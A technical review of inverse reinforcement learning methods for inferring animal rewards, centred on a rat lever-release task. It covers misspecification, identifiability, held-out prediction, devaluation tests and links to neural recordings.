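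The paper's model also does not match its task. It uses the same states that Kalweit and colleagues used for a single delay, with time bins up to 1.2 seconds followed by "before cue" and "cue". These states can represent a cue at 1.6 seconds but not the cue at 0.6 seconds in the short trials.

### The time it takes to let go

The model treats each release as chosen in the bin where it happens. But the rat has to feel the vibration, start to move and push the lever 2 mm before the equipment counts a release. In the experiment where Alyahyay and colleagues silenced neurons, the average reaction time on correct trials without the laser was 0.36 seconds, nearly two bins. A release in one bin may therefore reflect a decision made in the previous bin or earlier. A release 0.05 seconds after the cue must have begun before the cue, although the model counts it as a correct response.

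Imagine a rat that always starts to let go as soon as it feels the vibration. Its release probabilities in the three bins of the response window are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.80, which gives an average reaction time of about 0.34 seconds. IAVI's rewards for releasing in those bins are −0.82, 0.55 and 0.69. The rat is releasing as fast as it can, but the negative reward makes it seem to dislike releasing immediately.

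The recordings suggest that late releases have a similar explanation. Alyahyay and colleagues found that movement-related neurons in the RFA responded to the cue in much the same way on late and correct trials. In the CFA, which executes movements, the response came later on late trials. They conclude that the rats' brains had registered the cue and that the delay arose between registering it and moving. An IRL model has to explain the same trials by a reward for holding the lever.

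A researcher could add a state for a movement that the rat has begun and can no longer stop. The model would then assign the release to the time bin in which the rat committed to it. But the researcher can't tell from the release times alone how long that state should last, and would need to measure the delay separately.

### Two kinds of trial in one data set

Pooling trials can make a rat appear to have a preference that it never has. Suppose that on 40 trials a rat releases the lever with probability 0.5 in every bin, and on 40 others it is distracted and never releases. The table shows the pooled trials over three bins. Its last two columns show the reward IAVI infers for holding.

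| Bin | First kind still holding | Distracted trials still holding | Releases | Pooled release probability | Discount 0 | Discount 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.549 | −0.128 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 0.167 | 0.805 | 0.255 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 0.10 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

The inferred rewards describe a rat that likes holding the lever more and more as the trial goes on, but its preference doesn't change within any trial. On some trials the rat is indifferent throughout, and on the others it is distracted and holds throughout. The release probability falls because the indifferent trials tend to end early, leaving a growing share of distracted ones. With a discount factor of 1, part of the rise in the inferred reward for holding comes from the approaching end of the trial, but with a discount factor of 0, all of it comes from the mixture of trials.

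Economists see the same effect in unemployment records. The longer people have been unemployed, the less likely they are to find work, partly because those who find jobs easily have already left the group.

A mixture like this is plausible for the rats, which worked for water and presumably became less thirsty as a session went on. The reproduction check would not reveal it, because the inferred reward matches the pooled releases exactly. The order of the trials might reveal it, since distracted trials would probably come in runs. Some IRL methods allow for this by fitting several rewards that the animal can switch between.

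### A rat with false beliefs

A rat may also choose sensibly from a mistaken belief about the task. Suppose the rat in the 100-trial example believes that the response window closes after bin 3, when it actually closes after bin 4. If its reward is 1.10 for sugar water and its penalty is 0.66 for releasing early, then with a softmax policy, the hard backup and no discounting, its release probabilities in bins 1 to 4 would be 0.15, 0.15, 0.75 and 0.50. The recorded ones were 0.10, 0.20, 0.75 and 0.50. The differences in the first two bins are each less than 1.5 standard errors.

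Two rewards and one false belief explain these data about as well as can be expected with 100 trials. IAVI, which assumes that the rat knows the rules, assigns a reward of 0 to releasing in bin 4. On the false-belief account, the rat would want the drink for releasing in bin 4 as much as any other if it knew the drink was available. The releases fit both accounts, but only the false-belief account implies that the rat would change its behaviour after learning the true length of the window.

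*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* proposes a method for inferring an animal's beliefs and rewards together. The method assumes that the animal takes the best actions according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong. The animal does not observe the state of the world directly, so it chooses actions based on a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given what it has sensed and done so far.

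The researcher writes down a family of possible models, each with its own numbers for the rewards, how actions change the world, and how reliable the animal's senses are. A neural network takes these numbers as part of its input and learns the best policy for every model in the family. A search then finds the numbers that make the recorded actions most probable. Since the researcher can't see what the animal sensed, the method fills in the most likely observations.

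The test was a virtual-reality task in which an agent steers towards a briefly visible "firefly" and earns a reward for stopping close enough to it. The agent has to judge its own movement from noisy visual cues, so it can stop in the wrong place because it misjudges its speed, even if it values the reward as much as a more accurate agent does. In both one-dimensional and two-dimensional versions of the task, the method recovered the assumptions of simulated agents to within the error that limited data allow. These agents belonged to the family of models that the search covered, but there is no guarantee that a live animal does.

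The animal must know the basic structure of the task and be mistaken only about certain numbers. The method needs this restriction because, in general, different combinations of rewards and beliefs can explain the same actions. For the lever task, the family might include the rat's estimates of the cue time and the window's length, and a single value for the drink. If a separate reward were also fitted for every bin, as in IAVI, the rewards could compensate for any false belief, and we couldn't infer what the rat believed from its releases.

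### Why a simpler explanation need not be the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we cannot infer an agent's reward by choosing the combination of reward and irrationality that takes the fewest words to describe. They call the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a planner, so the task is to split an observed policy into a planner and a reward. Without limits on the planner, any reward fits any policy, because some planner turns that reward into that policy.

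They then measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Three absurd explanations turn out to be nearly as simple as any explanation can be:

- The animal wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions.
- The animal thinks only of the present moment, and its reward is for doing exactly what it does.
- The animal hates doing exactly what it does, and always picks the action it likes least.

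Any planner and reward that fit the policy can generate it, so together they cannot be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so it can't be much more complex than the policy and must be close to the simplest explanation. Reward C from the previous section is a softmax version of the second item, because it combines a discount factor of 0 with rewards copied from the log-odds of release.

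The same reasoning applies to the sign of the reward. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, so does the opposite reward combined with a planner that pursues the opposite of the reward it is given, and this second description is barely longer than the first. A rat that loves sugar water and is fairly good at getting it behaves just like a rat that hates sugar water and is terrible at avoiding it. Watching the rat in more tasks may not help, because the same perverse planner can explain its behaviour in every task.

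The further claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that human biases take a lot of information to describe, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating the two. These arguments show that a sensible explanation is complicated, but the behaviour is complicated too, so the sensible explanation could still be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, an explanation with the opposite reward would generate the same behaviour and be almost as short.

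In their view, inferring the reward requires an assumption about planners or rewards that observing behaviour can't supply. Some of these assumptions are easy to accept for a rat. The experimenters restricted its water, and a thirsty mammal presumably wants to drink. That is enough to reject the hypothesis that the rat hates sugar water, but not to determine how well it keeps time or how much it dislikes waiting.

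### How wrong the softmax can be

Skalse and Abate ask when the inferred reward is still good enough if a researcher assumes Boltzmann rationality but the animal follows some other rule.

If the reward only has to identify the best actions, the softmax model gives the right answer whenever the animal takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often. The exact probabilities don't matter, so the model would still work for a rat that follows some other rule favouring better actions.

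However, the rats in the examples above do not meet this condition, because in each case the most frequent action is a poor guide to the best one. The rat with a movement delay releases only 10% of the time just after the cue, although it gains nothing by holding on. The rat that times the cue also holds more often than it releases for the first 0.4 seconds of the response window. The rat that believes the window has closed is indifferent in bin 4, when it could still get a drink.

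A stricter standard requires the reward to rank every policy correctly, including bad ones. Under the softmax model, the inferred reward is guaranteed to meet this standard if the temperature is wrong, but not if any other assumption is. If the discount factor or transitions are wrong, the reward may not even identify the best actions. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a reward that ranks policies almost correctly, but left the question for later work.

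Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, finds no such guarantee. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies identically and 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. Even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transitions can put the inferred reward almost 0.5 or more away from the true one.

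Potential shaping adds rewards that cancel out only at the discount factor for which they were designed. If a researcher assumes a discount factor of 1 and the rat's is 0.99, a potential of 100 in the next bin leaves a spurious reward of 1 for moving there. A larger potential leaves a larger spurious reward, and the theorem puts no limit on the potential's size.

Small errors in the release probabilities can be just as harmful. The rat releases about half the time whether the reward is slightly above or slightly below zero, so a small change in the data can flip the sign of the inferred reward. In bin 4 of the 100-trial example, the rat released on 9 of 18 occasions, so one more release would have made releasing look better than holding, and one fewer would have made it look worse.

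These are worst cases, and they depend on rewards that a biologist might reject at once. In the 100-trial example, reducing the discount factor from 1 to 0.5 changed IAVI's rewards for releasing by less than 0.3 and did not reverse any of their signs. The paper suggests that limiting the allowed rewards could rule out the worst errors, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

Simulations give a better idea of how much damage is typical. *Human irrationality* (2021) inferred rewards from agents with various biases, in random decision processes and a driving task. The accuracy lost by always assuming Boltzmann rationality was far larger than the differences in accuracy between one known bias and another. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it can't see a better one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, the agent is assumed to have considered both, so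 the distant reward is inferred to be not much better. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the same work also found that the errors shrink as the model of behaviour improves.

### Softmax as a working approximation

There is a good case for the softmax model over its usual rivals. Skalse and Abate show that a model of perfect optimality tolerates no error about how the animal chooses, and that maximal causal entropy falls between it and softmax. Armstrong and Mindermann reject softmax as a general answer, but they cite work in which it explained several sets of human data better. They object that softmax treats mistakes as random, so an animal that repeats the same mistake appears to want the result.

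Release probabilities can never contradict the softmax formula because, as Skalse and Abate note, any policy that gives every action some chance is a softmax of some set of action values. This is another defence of the formula, but it means that the formula rules out no such policy, so the claim that the rat wants what the rewards describe needs separate support.

How much wrong assumptions about the animal matter depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to imitate behaviour can use a reward that differs from the animal's own, as long as it helps the imitation. Alyahyay and colleagues can defend their use of the model on similar grounds, because they use the reward to link neurons to lever releases and don't claim that the rat's brain computes it.

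More realistic models have their own difficulties. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* describes attempts to build in human traits, such as risk aversion or a discount rate that changes with the length of the delay. It also describes an attempt to learn the choice rule from data, which ran into serious practical problems. For the lever task, a researcher could keep the softmax and correct the most likely errors one at a time, for instance by adding a movement delay or analysing the beginning and end of each session separately.

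## Behavioural tests that a wrong reward can fail

Almost any reward passes the reproduction check, including one that rests on false assumptions about the rat. Other behavioural tests are harder to pass. Recovering a known reward from a simulated rat can expose faults in the method. Predicting new trials, limiting the reward to a few free parameters and changing the task can expose faults in the reward itself. Of these three, changing the task can expose the most faults.

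### Recovering a known reward

Kalweit and colleagues tested IAVI on a simulated agent with a known reward, and a researcher can do the same for the lever task. The researcher chooses a reward, computes the release probabilities it implies, simulates about as many trials as the real rat completed, and infers a reward from them. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how widely the inferred rewards scatter around the chosen one. With 100 trials of the example task, errors of about 0.2 per bin are normal.

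The researcher has to express both rewards in the same convention before comparing them. Suppose the simulated rat has reward B from the earlier comparison, in which holding is worth 0. IAVI returns reward A instead, so the inferred reward for releasing in bin 3 is 0.55 too low, however many trials the rat completes.

Pearson correlation, a common score in these studies, can be high even when the inferred reward has the wrong sign at some times. If the simulated rat has reward B and the researcher wrongly assumes the soft backup, the method returns reward D. The release rewards under B and D have a correlation of 0.82, but they have opposite signs in both bins before the cue.

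Most studies of richer behaviour begin with a recovery test. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how the worm *C. elegans* finds its preferred temperature. A worm's state in their model is the temperature and how fast it is changing. By default the worm keeps moving as it was, and it pays a cost for steering towards states with a higher value $v$:

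$$\pi(s'\mid s)\propto p(s'\mid s)\,e^{v(s')}$$

Here $p$ describes the default movement. The team designed a value function, simulated worms that followed it, and tried to recover the function. Requiring neighbouring states to have similar values cut the error on test data by 88.1%.

In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) model the reward at each location as a weighted sum of a few fixed "goal maps", with weights that change gradually over time. They simulated 200 trajectories on a 5 by 5 grid, in which the weight on the water map fell over 50 steps while the weight on the home map rose. Their method recovered both maps and both weight curves, up to an arbitrary constant and scale. A model with three maps predicted new trajectories as well as a model with two, so prediction alone could not show how many maps there were.

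Zhu and colleagues assume instead that the animal switches abruptly between several rewards, which they call intentions. Each time their simulated agent hits a barrier on the 5 by 5 grid mentioned earlier, it has a 30% chance of switching between heading for its goal and turning back. They generated 1,024 trajectories and measured the expected value difference, where lower is better. Their method scored 5.58 for heading to the goal and 6.39 for turning back. With its best setting, the drifting-reward method scored 2.97 for heading to the goal, but it struggled to recover the policy of turning back.

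*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, a method that lets the reward depend on previous locations and the chance of switching rewards depend on the current location. In the paper's simulation, water was available only once per visit, so its value depended on where the agent had just been. Only the full model recovered the rewards accurately. It still did reasonably well after the researchers scrambled up to 30% of the states and actions in the training data.

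Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replaced the switching rule with a small neural network that summarises the whole trajectory so far. Their simulated agent becomes more likely to give up with every barrier it meets. In their results, the new method had a lower expected value difference than a single fixed IAVI reward for the second goal (5.60 against 6.74) but a higher one for the first (2.40 against 2.06), although they write that it had the lowest for both.

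*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* describes behaviour as a changing blend of shared components, or motifs. On a 3 by 3 grid with nine tasks, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. The paper also compares recovered rewards with "ground truth" for real mice in a maze, but that ground truth was itself inferred from the mice's behaviour. Agreement there shows that two methods give similar answers, but both could be wrong.

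Passing a recovery test rules out programming errors, too little data and excessive smoothing. It can't show that real animals choose as the simulated ones do, because the simulation usually relies on the same assumptions as the method. A researcher can make the test harder by simulating an animal that violates those assumptions, such as the rat in the previous section that misjudges time, and checking how misleading the inferred reward becomes.

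### Predicting held-out trials

The next test uses real behaviour. The researcher infers a reward from some trials, predicts the rest, and scores the predictions by their average log-likelihood:

$$\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\hat P(t_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the outcome of held-out trial $i$, either a release in a given bin or a late trial, and $\hat P$ is the predicted release distribution. Scores closer to 0 are better.

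Suppose the rat in the 100-trial example completes 100 new trials, with 13, 16, 51 and 12 releases in the four bins and 8 late trials. The table shows how well several models fitted to the original trials predict the new ones.

| Model | Numbers fitted | Log-likelihood per new trial |
|---|---|---|
| Release half the time in every bin | 0 | −1.93 |
| Sugar-water reward with $k=2.2$ | 1 | −1.52 |
| Stored release probabilities | 4 | −1.37 |
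| IAVI reward | 4 | −1.37 |

The last two scores must be identical because the IAVI reward reproduces the stored probabilities. A reward with a free number for every bin can beat the stored probabilities only if its fitting procedure smooths the data, and a researcher could smooth the stored probabilities too.

The first two rows show why the comparison model matters. The sugar-water reward easily beats a random policy, even though the original trials had already ruled that reward out. Beating a random policy is therefore weak evidence that a reward is right.

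The published tests on real animals differ widely in what they compare.

| Study | Held-out data | Rival models | Fitted rival without an inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Each ninth of the worm recordings in turn | The same method without the rate of temperature change | No |
| Ashwood and colleagues | 20% of 200 and of 207 mouse trajectories in a labyrinth | Random policy, two fixed-reward methods | No |
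| Zhu and colleagues, labyrinth | 20% of 200 and of 207 trajectories | Random policy, drifting reward | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, two spouts | Each fifth of 64 sessions from 9 mice in turn | Forgetting Q-learning | Yes |
| Ke and colleagues, labyrinth | 20% of 238 trajectories of 500 steps | Fixed reward, simpler switching rewards | No |
| Ke and colleagues, open arena | 20% of 159 sequences of 300 behaviours | Two hidden Markov models, among others | Yes |
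| Sheng and colleagues, labyrinth | Each fifth of the same 238 trajectories in turn | Fixed rewards, SWIRL | No |

The worm study's cross-validation mainly tests what the worms sense. Adding the rate of temperature change to a state that already included temperature made the movements of fed worms significantly easier to predict (p = 0.0002). The team also shuffled the temperature records into 1,000 artificial data sets that kept the original autocorrelation. None of these showed the worms' strategies of heading for the preferred temperature or following a constant one as strongly as the real data did. This rules out aimless movement, but a model that stored the worms' movements and had no reward function might have predicted them equally well.

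All the labyrinth studies use recordings from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Two groups of ten mice roamed a dark maze with 127 nodes for seven hours. One group was thirsty and could drink at one end point, at most once every 90 seconds.

Ashwood and colleagues found a water map and a home map for the thirsty mice. The water port was the most rewarding place at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For the other mice, they found a home map and an "explore" map. Their drifting reward predicted held-out trajectories far better than either fixed-reward method, which is good evidence that the mice's policy changed during a trajectory. A comparison with a table of turning probabilities that also changed with time would have shown whether the reward itself improved the predictions.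 They also chose the model's settings using the held-out score, which somewhat inflates the published score.

The labyrinth test of Zhu and colleagues evaluates only the policy. Their method assigns each step to an intention and uses IAVI to compute a reward for each intention. Since IAVI reproduces the choice frequencies it is given, a program that stored those frequencies for each intention would assign the steps in the same way and make the same predictions. The method's success is therefore evidence that the mice switched between policies, but it does not show what they wanted. The same applies to Sheng and colleagues, who also use IAVI.

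Sheng and colleagues report a test log-likelihood of −0.65 per step with three intentions, against −0.73 for SWIRL and about −0.87 for a single reward. However, their network receives the mouse's current action before it assigns an intention, so it can favour whichever intention makes that action likely. If the test score uses those assignments, part of the improvement comes from using the action that the model is supposed to predict, and adding intentions gives the network more to choose from. The score kept rising as intentions were added, reaching −0.52 with six.

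Rosenberg and colleagues had already modelled the mice's choices without inferring a reward, which provides a benchmark. Their best models left about 1.24 bits of uncertainty per decision, compared with 1.58 bits for a random choice among three options. In natural logarithms, 1.24 bits is a log-likelihood of −0.86, about the same as the later study achieved with a single reward. The comparison is rough because the scores may not cover the same decisions, but it suggests that beating a random policy is too weak a test of an inferred reward.

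In the two-spout task, Zhu and colleagues included a rival model that infers no reward. This model, forgetting Q-learning, estimates the value of each spout from the water the mouse has received, and its estimate for the unused spout fades over time. Models with several intentions predicted choices substantially better than a model with one. In the three-intention version, mice chose correctly 86% of the time in an "exploitation" mode, 64% when "disengaged" and 56% in an "exploration" mode. The last two modes explain errors that would count as noise under a single strategy, but modes without rewards could explain them too.

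Ke and colleagues made the closest comparison between models with and without a reward. They analysed mice in an empty arena as sequences of nine common behaviours, such as grooming and sniffing. SWIRL and the hidden Markov models they compared it with both switch between modes, but each mode of a hidden Markov model stores only the probability that one behaviour follows another. Every version of SWIRL predicted held-out sequences better than the hidden Markov models, and the researchers concluded that learning rewards helps to explain behaviour. But an action in SWIRL is the choice of the next behaviour, so a mode has 81 rewards and 81 transition probabilities. Both kinds of model can therefore describe the same policies, and the difference in scores probably comes from how the researchers fitted them.

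*Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (Nicoletti and Celani, 2026) offers another kind of rival. The model has a few internal states, each with its own action probabilities, and rules for moving between states after each action and observation. In one test, a simulated agent added up digits and chose its next action based on whether the total was odd or even. From 50 sequences of 100 steps, the method found an exact description with three states. When fitted to real mice in a task where the better option changes, models with a few states reproduced the behaviour accurately. For the lever task, such a model might have one state for waiting and another for having felt the vibration.

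Recent work also tests whether a model can generate long stretches of realistic behaviour. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, inferred rewards for mice that hunted crickets and mice that learned a labyrinth with cues. Their models predicted held-out actions and generated extended behaviour with key features of the animals' performance. The abstract includes no comparison with a model without rewards. Generating behaviour is harder than predicting one action at a time, because small errors can accumulate, but a good enough policy fitted without inferring a reward could also do it.

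### Limiting the reward to a few numbers

A reward with fewer free numbers than there are release probabilities can fail even on the trials used to fit it. For the 100-trial example, a researcher might allow three numbers: a reward $e$ for releasing before the cue, a reward $w$ for releasing in the response window, and a cost $c$ for each bin of holding. These are the things a biologist would probably think of first. With a discount factor of 1, the hard backup and a value of 0 for the end of the trial, we can choose them to match bins 4, 3 and 2 exactly:

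$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Bin 4:}\quad & w+c=0, & \text{so } w&=-c, & V&=-c\\
\text{Bin 3:}\quad & w+c-V=c=1.099, & \text{so } w&=-1.099, & V&=-1.099\\
\text{Bin 2:}\quad & e+1.099+1.099=-1.386, & \text{so } e&=-3.584, & V&=-2.197
\end{aligned}$$

The $V$ at the end of each line is the value of that bin, and the line for the bin before it uses that value. Nothing remains to adjust in bin 1. The log-odds of release in that bin are −3.584 + 1.099 + 2.197 = −0.288, which gives a release probability of 0.43, compared with the rat's 0.10.

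The rat usually releases the lever in bin 3 instead of waiting, so the model infers that holding has a negative reward. Under that reward, the rat should be more likely to release in bin 1 than in bin 2, because it has more holding ahead of it. The recorded rat was less likely to release in bin 1 than in bin 2.

Fitting all four bins together is a fairer test than matching three exactly, because the best overall fit spreads the error across bins. This fit gives release probabilities of 0.18, 0.11, 0.64 and 0.50. Its log-likelihood is 7.6 lower than that of a model that stores one probability per bin. Doubling this difference gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 15.2. If the three-number reward were correct, a value this high would occur in only about 1 of 10,000 experiments, so the data refute it.

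Changing the assumptions doesn't easily make this reward fit the data. With the soft backup, matching the last three bins requires a release probability of 0.55 in bin 1, which is even worse. With a discount factor of 0.5, the best fit still gives a statistic of 9.7, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. The statistic falls below the threshold only when the discount factor is close to 0, and the penalty for holding then has to be enormous.

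The refutation applies to the combination of the reward, the softmax policy and the assumption that the rat knows the rules. In the previous section, two rewards and a false belief about the response window fitted the same trials well. A researcher could also add a fourth number to the reward, such as a different cost of holding after the cue. The example would then have as many numbers as bins, so the fit would be perfect but uninformative. The real task has eleven bins, so a reward with four numbers could still fail.

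Held-out prediction is also more useful when the reward is restricted. On the 100 new trials above, the three-number reward scores −1.40, which is worse than the −1.37 scored by an equally simple model that has no reward and stores three probabilities, one of them shared by bins 1 and 2. But the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.025, so these new trials alone would not have ruled the reward out.

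A correct restriction can improve predictions because it leaves fewer numbers to fit, and each fitted number reflects some noise in the training data. With $n$ training trials, each fitted number lowers the expected score on new trials by roughly $1/(2n)$. If a reward function with three fitted numbers were correct for rat 1, it should score about 0.04 higher per trial than eleven stored probabilities.

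The discount factor can also affect predictions once the reward has few free parameters. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) show in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a shorter planning horizon limits how complex the learned policy can be, which reduces overfitting when data are scarce. They recommend choosing the horizon by cross-validation. The discount factor that predicts best may therefore reflect the amount of data rather than the animal's patience. In the open-arena data, Ke and colleagues found very similar results with discount factors of 0.7 and 0.95. They took this as a sign that the choice hardly mattered, but it also means they could not tell from the behaviour which value was right.

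Comparing restricted rewards can test a specific hypothesis. Ke and colleagues compared versions of SWIRL to test whether mice remember where they have been. In the labyrinth, versions whose reward depended on previous locations predicted better, and using four locations scored better than using two. In the open arena, adding the previous behaviour made predictions worse. Ke and colleagues suggest that mice in the arena respond only to their current behaviour, but point out that merging repeated behaviours had distorted the timing in the data.

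### Do rewards drift or switch?

Ashwood and colleagues argue that an animal's rewards drift gradually, because thirst, fatigue and curiosity change slowly compared with individual decisions. Zhu and colleagues argue that rewards switch abruptly, citing evidence that mice alternate between distinct strategies in perceptual tasks. Their switching model predicted the labyrinth mice's behaviour better than the drifting one, and they conclude that a step function describes the mice's intentions better than a smooth curve.

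That comparison changed several things at once. Their method had already outperformed its rival on the simulated grid when each used a single reward, perhaps because its rewards can depend on the action, so some of its advantage does not come from switching. Letting the drifting weights vary more did little to help on the grid, but the simulated agent there was designed to switch.

The drifting model also uses the same weight curves for every trajectory. Suppose a rat's release probability drops abruptly from 0.75 to 0.25 at a random point in each session. Averaged over many sessions, the probability falls in a straight line, although it never takes an intermediate value in any session. The smooth curves for the labyrinth mice could likewise come from mice that switched abruptly at different times. In Zhu and colleagues' average, the "thirsty" intention fades gradually, although their model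 has only abrupt switches.

The number of intentions is also uncertain. For the thirsty mice, Zhu and colleagues chose two, "thirsty" and "tired", using a score that penalises extra parameters. Ke and colleagues chose three, adding exploration, and found that a fourth mainly split exploration in two. Sheng and colleagues also chose three, partly because the task has two obvious goals, although more intentions gave better scores. Zhu and colleagues used short, similar trajectories, while the other two studies used long, unsorted ones, which may explain part of the difference.

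*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs* argues for continuous blending on different grounds. A mouse can groom and turn at the same time, and a model that allows only one label at a time can't represent the combination. On recordings of freely moving mice, the blended model distinguished real movements from mismatched ones better than three other models did. The researchers did not infer rewards from those recordings, so the result is about how mice move and doesn't show whether their goals change smoothly.

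An animal's reward may drift on one timescale and switch on another. Jha and colleagues' framework allows either kind of change. They found that mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives during a trial, while the rewards of mice in the cued labyrinth changed as they learned. A direct test would fit a drifting reward and a switching reward to the same trajectories, using the same kind of reward in both models and letting each trajectory have its own time course.

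### Predicting behaviour after a change

The strongest behavioural test is to infer a reward from one version of the task and use it to predict behaviour in another before looking at the new data. A correct reward has its clearest advantage over stored release probabilities in this test.

The simplest change to the lever task is to move the cue, and Alyahyay and colleagues' experiment already does this by using hold times of 0.6 and 1.6 seconds. Suppose a researcher infers a reward from the long trials, assigns it to bins by their distance from the cue, and predicts the short trials. A short trial has three bins before the cue instead of eight, so there are fewer chances to release too early. The rats got 88% of the long trials right, so the prediction for the short trials is at least 88%, but they got 78% of those right.

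This prediction fails. A rat can't know which kind of trial it is in until 0.6 seconds have passed, so early releases should be at least as common on long trials as on short ones. The extra errors on short trials must then be mostly late releases, perhaps because the rats were less ready for a cue that came so soon. Release probabilities aligned with the cue would give the same wrong prediction, so the problem may be the states the researcher chose rather than the reward.

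Changing the cue time may also fail to distinguish a reward function from a simple rule. A rat that releases the lever whenever it feels a vibration would still respond correctly at a new cue time, and a model with one internal state for waiting and one for responding would predict this without a reward function. Reducing the value of the sugar water is a better test. Psychologists have long used this method, called devaluation, to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits.

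The researcher could let the rat drink its fill of sugar water before a session, then run the trials without delivering any, so that the rat can't learn anything new from the outcome. Drinking its fill makes the sugar water worth less to the rat by an unknown amount $\delta$. In bin 4 of the example, nothing follows either action, so the drop in the log-odds of release equals $\delta$. Since $\delta$ is the only unknown, each reward then predicts the other three bins. If the release probability in bin 4 fell from 0.50 to 0.27, $\delta$ would be 1, and the predictions would be as follows.

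| Model | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored probabilities (habit) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Rewards A and B | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Reward C (discount factor 0) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Reward D (soft backup) | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

All four rewards fit the original releases perfectly, but they can't all pass this test. If the rat released no more often before the cue than it used to, that would count against A, B and D. About 100 trials would be enough to separate A from C, but hardly enough to separate A from D. The test can't distinguish A from B, which differ only by potential shaping.

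The prediction assumes that drinking changes only the value of the sugar water. A rat that is no longer thirsty might also find holding the lever more tedious, care less about errors or refuse to press it at all. The researcher could check this by giving the rat plain food before some sessions to see whether being full has the same effect.

Two of the studies above had the data for such a test but fitted each condition separately. Ashwood and colleagues could have removed the water map from the thirsty mice's reward and used the rest to predict the behaviour of mice that were not thirsty. Their results suggest that this would have failed, because the mice that were not thirsty needed an "explore" map that did not appear in the thirsty mice's reward. Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted new value functions for starved worms and for worms without certain temperature-sensing neurons. They found that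 starved worms avoid the temperature at which they grew up and ignore how fast the temperature is changing. The fits describe how the strategies differ, but they don't test whether the fed worms' reward could have predicted the change in behaviour.

The worm experiment also allows a milder test. The worms moved on three temperature gradients, from 14 to 20 °C, 17 to 23 °C and 20 to 26 °C. A researcher could infer the reward from the coldest and warmest gradients and predict movement on the middle one, whose temperatures all appear in the other two but in a different arrangement.

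*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs* includes a test on new tasks, but it does not test a reward. Macaques practised drawing simple shapes and then copied new, more complex figures. The model learned 19 types of stroke from the practice drawings, and 86.9% of the strokes in the new figures closely matched one of them. A reference method that used human labels reached 90.3%. The model could therefore identify familiar movements that the monkeys reused in the new figures.

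## Relating the inferred reward to neural activity

Many reward functions can fit the same lever releases. If a rat's neural activity follows one of them, that might be a reason to prefer it to the others. In 2018, Yamaguchi and colleagues suggested comparing neural activity with the results of IRL, because a freely moving animal's internal rewards are hard to recognise in any other way. In NeuRL, Kalweit and colleagues use a rat's neural activity to predict when it will release the lever, with the inferred reward as an intermediate step.

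### From firing rates to releases

NeuRL's first step is IAVI, which gives a reward $r(s,a)$ for each bin and action. In the second step, the researchers fit a function that predicts these rewards from neural activity:

$$\hat r(\Phi(s),a)=\rho_a(\Phi(s);\theta)$$

Here $\Phi(s)$ contains one number per neuron, such as its firing rate in that bin. The researchers adjust the weights $\theta$ until the predicted rewards are as close as possible to the IAVI rewards. The function $\rho$ can be a weighted sum or a neural network.

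The third step applies the fitted function to new recordings to predict a reward for each bin. The forward calculation then turns these rewards into action values and a softmax policy.

Suppose a neuron fires at 2, 4, 6 and 8 spikes per second in the four bins of the 100-trial example. The best straight-line fit from these firing rates to IAVI's rewards for releasing gives −0.54, −0.26, 0.02 and 0.30, with the opposite signs for holding. The release probabilities predicted from these fitted rewards are 0.16, 0.31, 0.43 and 0.65, compared with the recorded 0.10, 0.20, 0.75 and 0.50. So a firing rate that simply rises with time is enough to predict the releases roughly.

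Kalweit and colleagues used two versions of the second step. To simulate silencing neurons, they averaged each neuron's activity over all trials and fitted a weighted sum of these averages by least squares. To predict single trials, they gave a neural network the spikes from each bin of each trial. They also gave it the time since the lever press, because a neuron fires few spikes in 0.2 seconds.

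### The single-trial test

The single-trial test used tenfold cross-validation. The researchers divided each rat's trials into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. They counted a bin as a predicted release if the model's probability of release in that bin was above 0.6. They compared the model with a neural-network classifier and logistic regression, which predict the action directly from the spikes, and with a random controller. The table shows the mean share of correct predictions and its standard deviation.

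| Method | Rat 1, exact bin | Rat 1, within two bins | Rat 2, exact bin | Rat 2, within two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRL | 0.36 ± 0.11 | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.70 ± 0.11 |
| Neural-network classifier | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.37 ± 0.17 | 0.34 ± 0.10 | 0.52 ± 0.10 |
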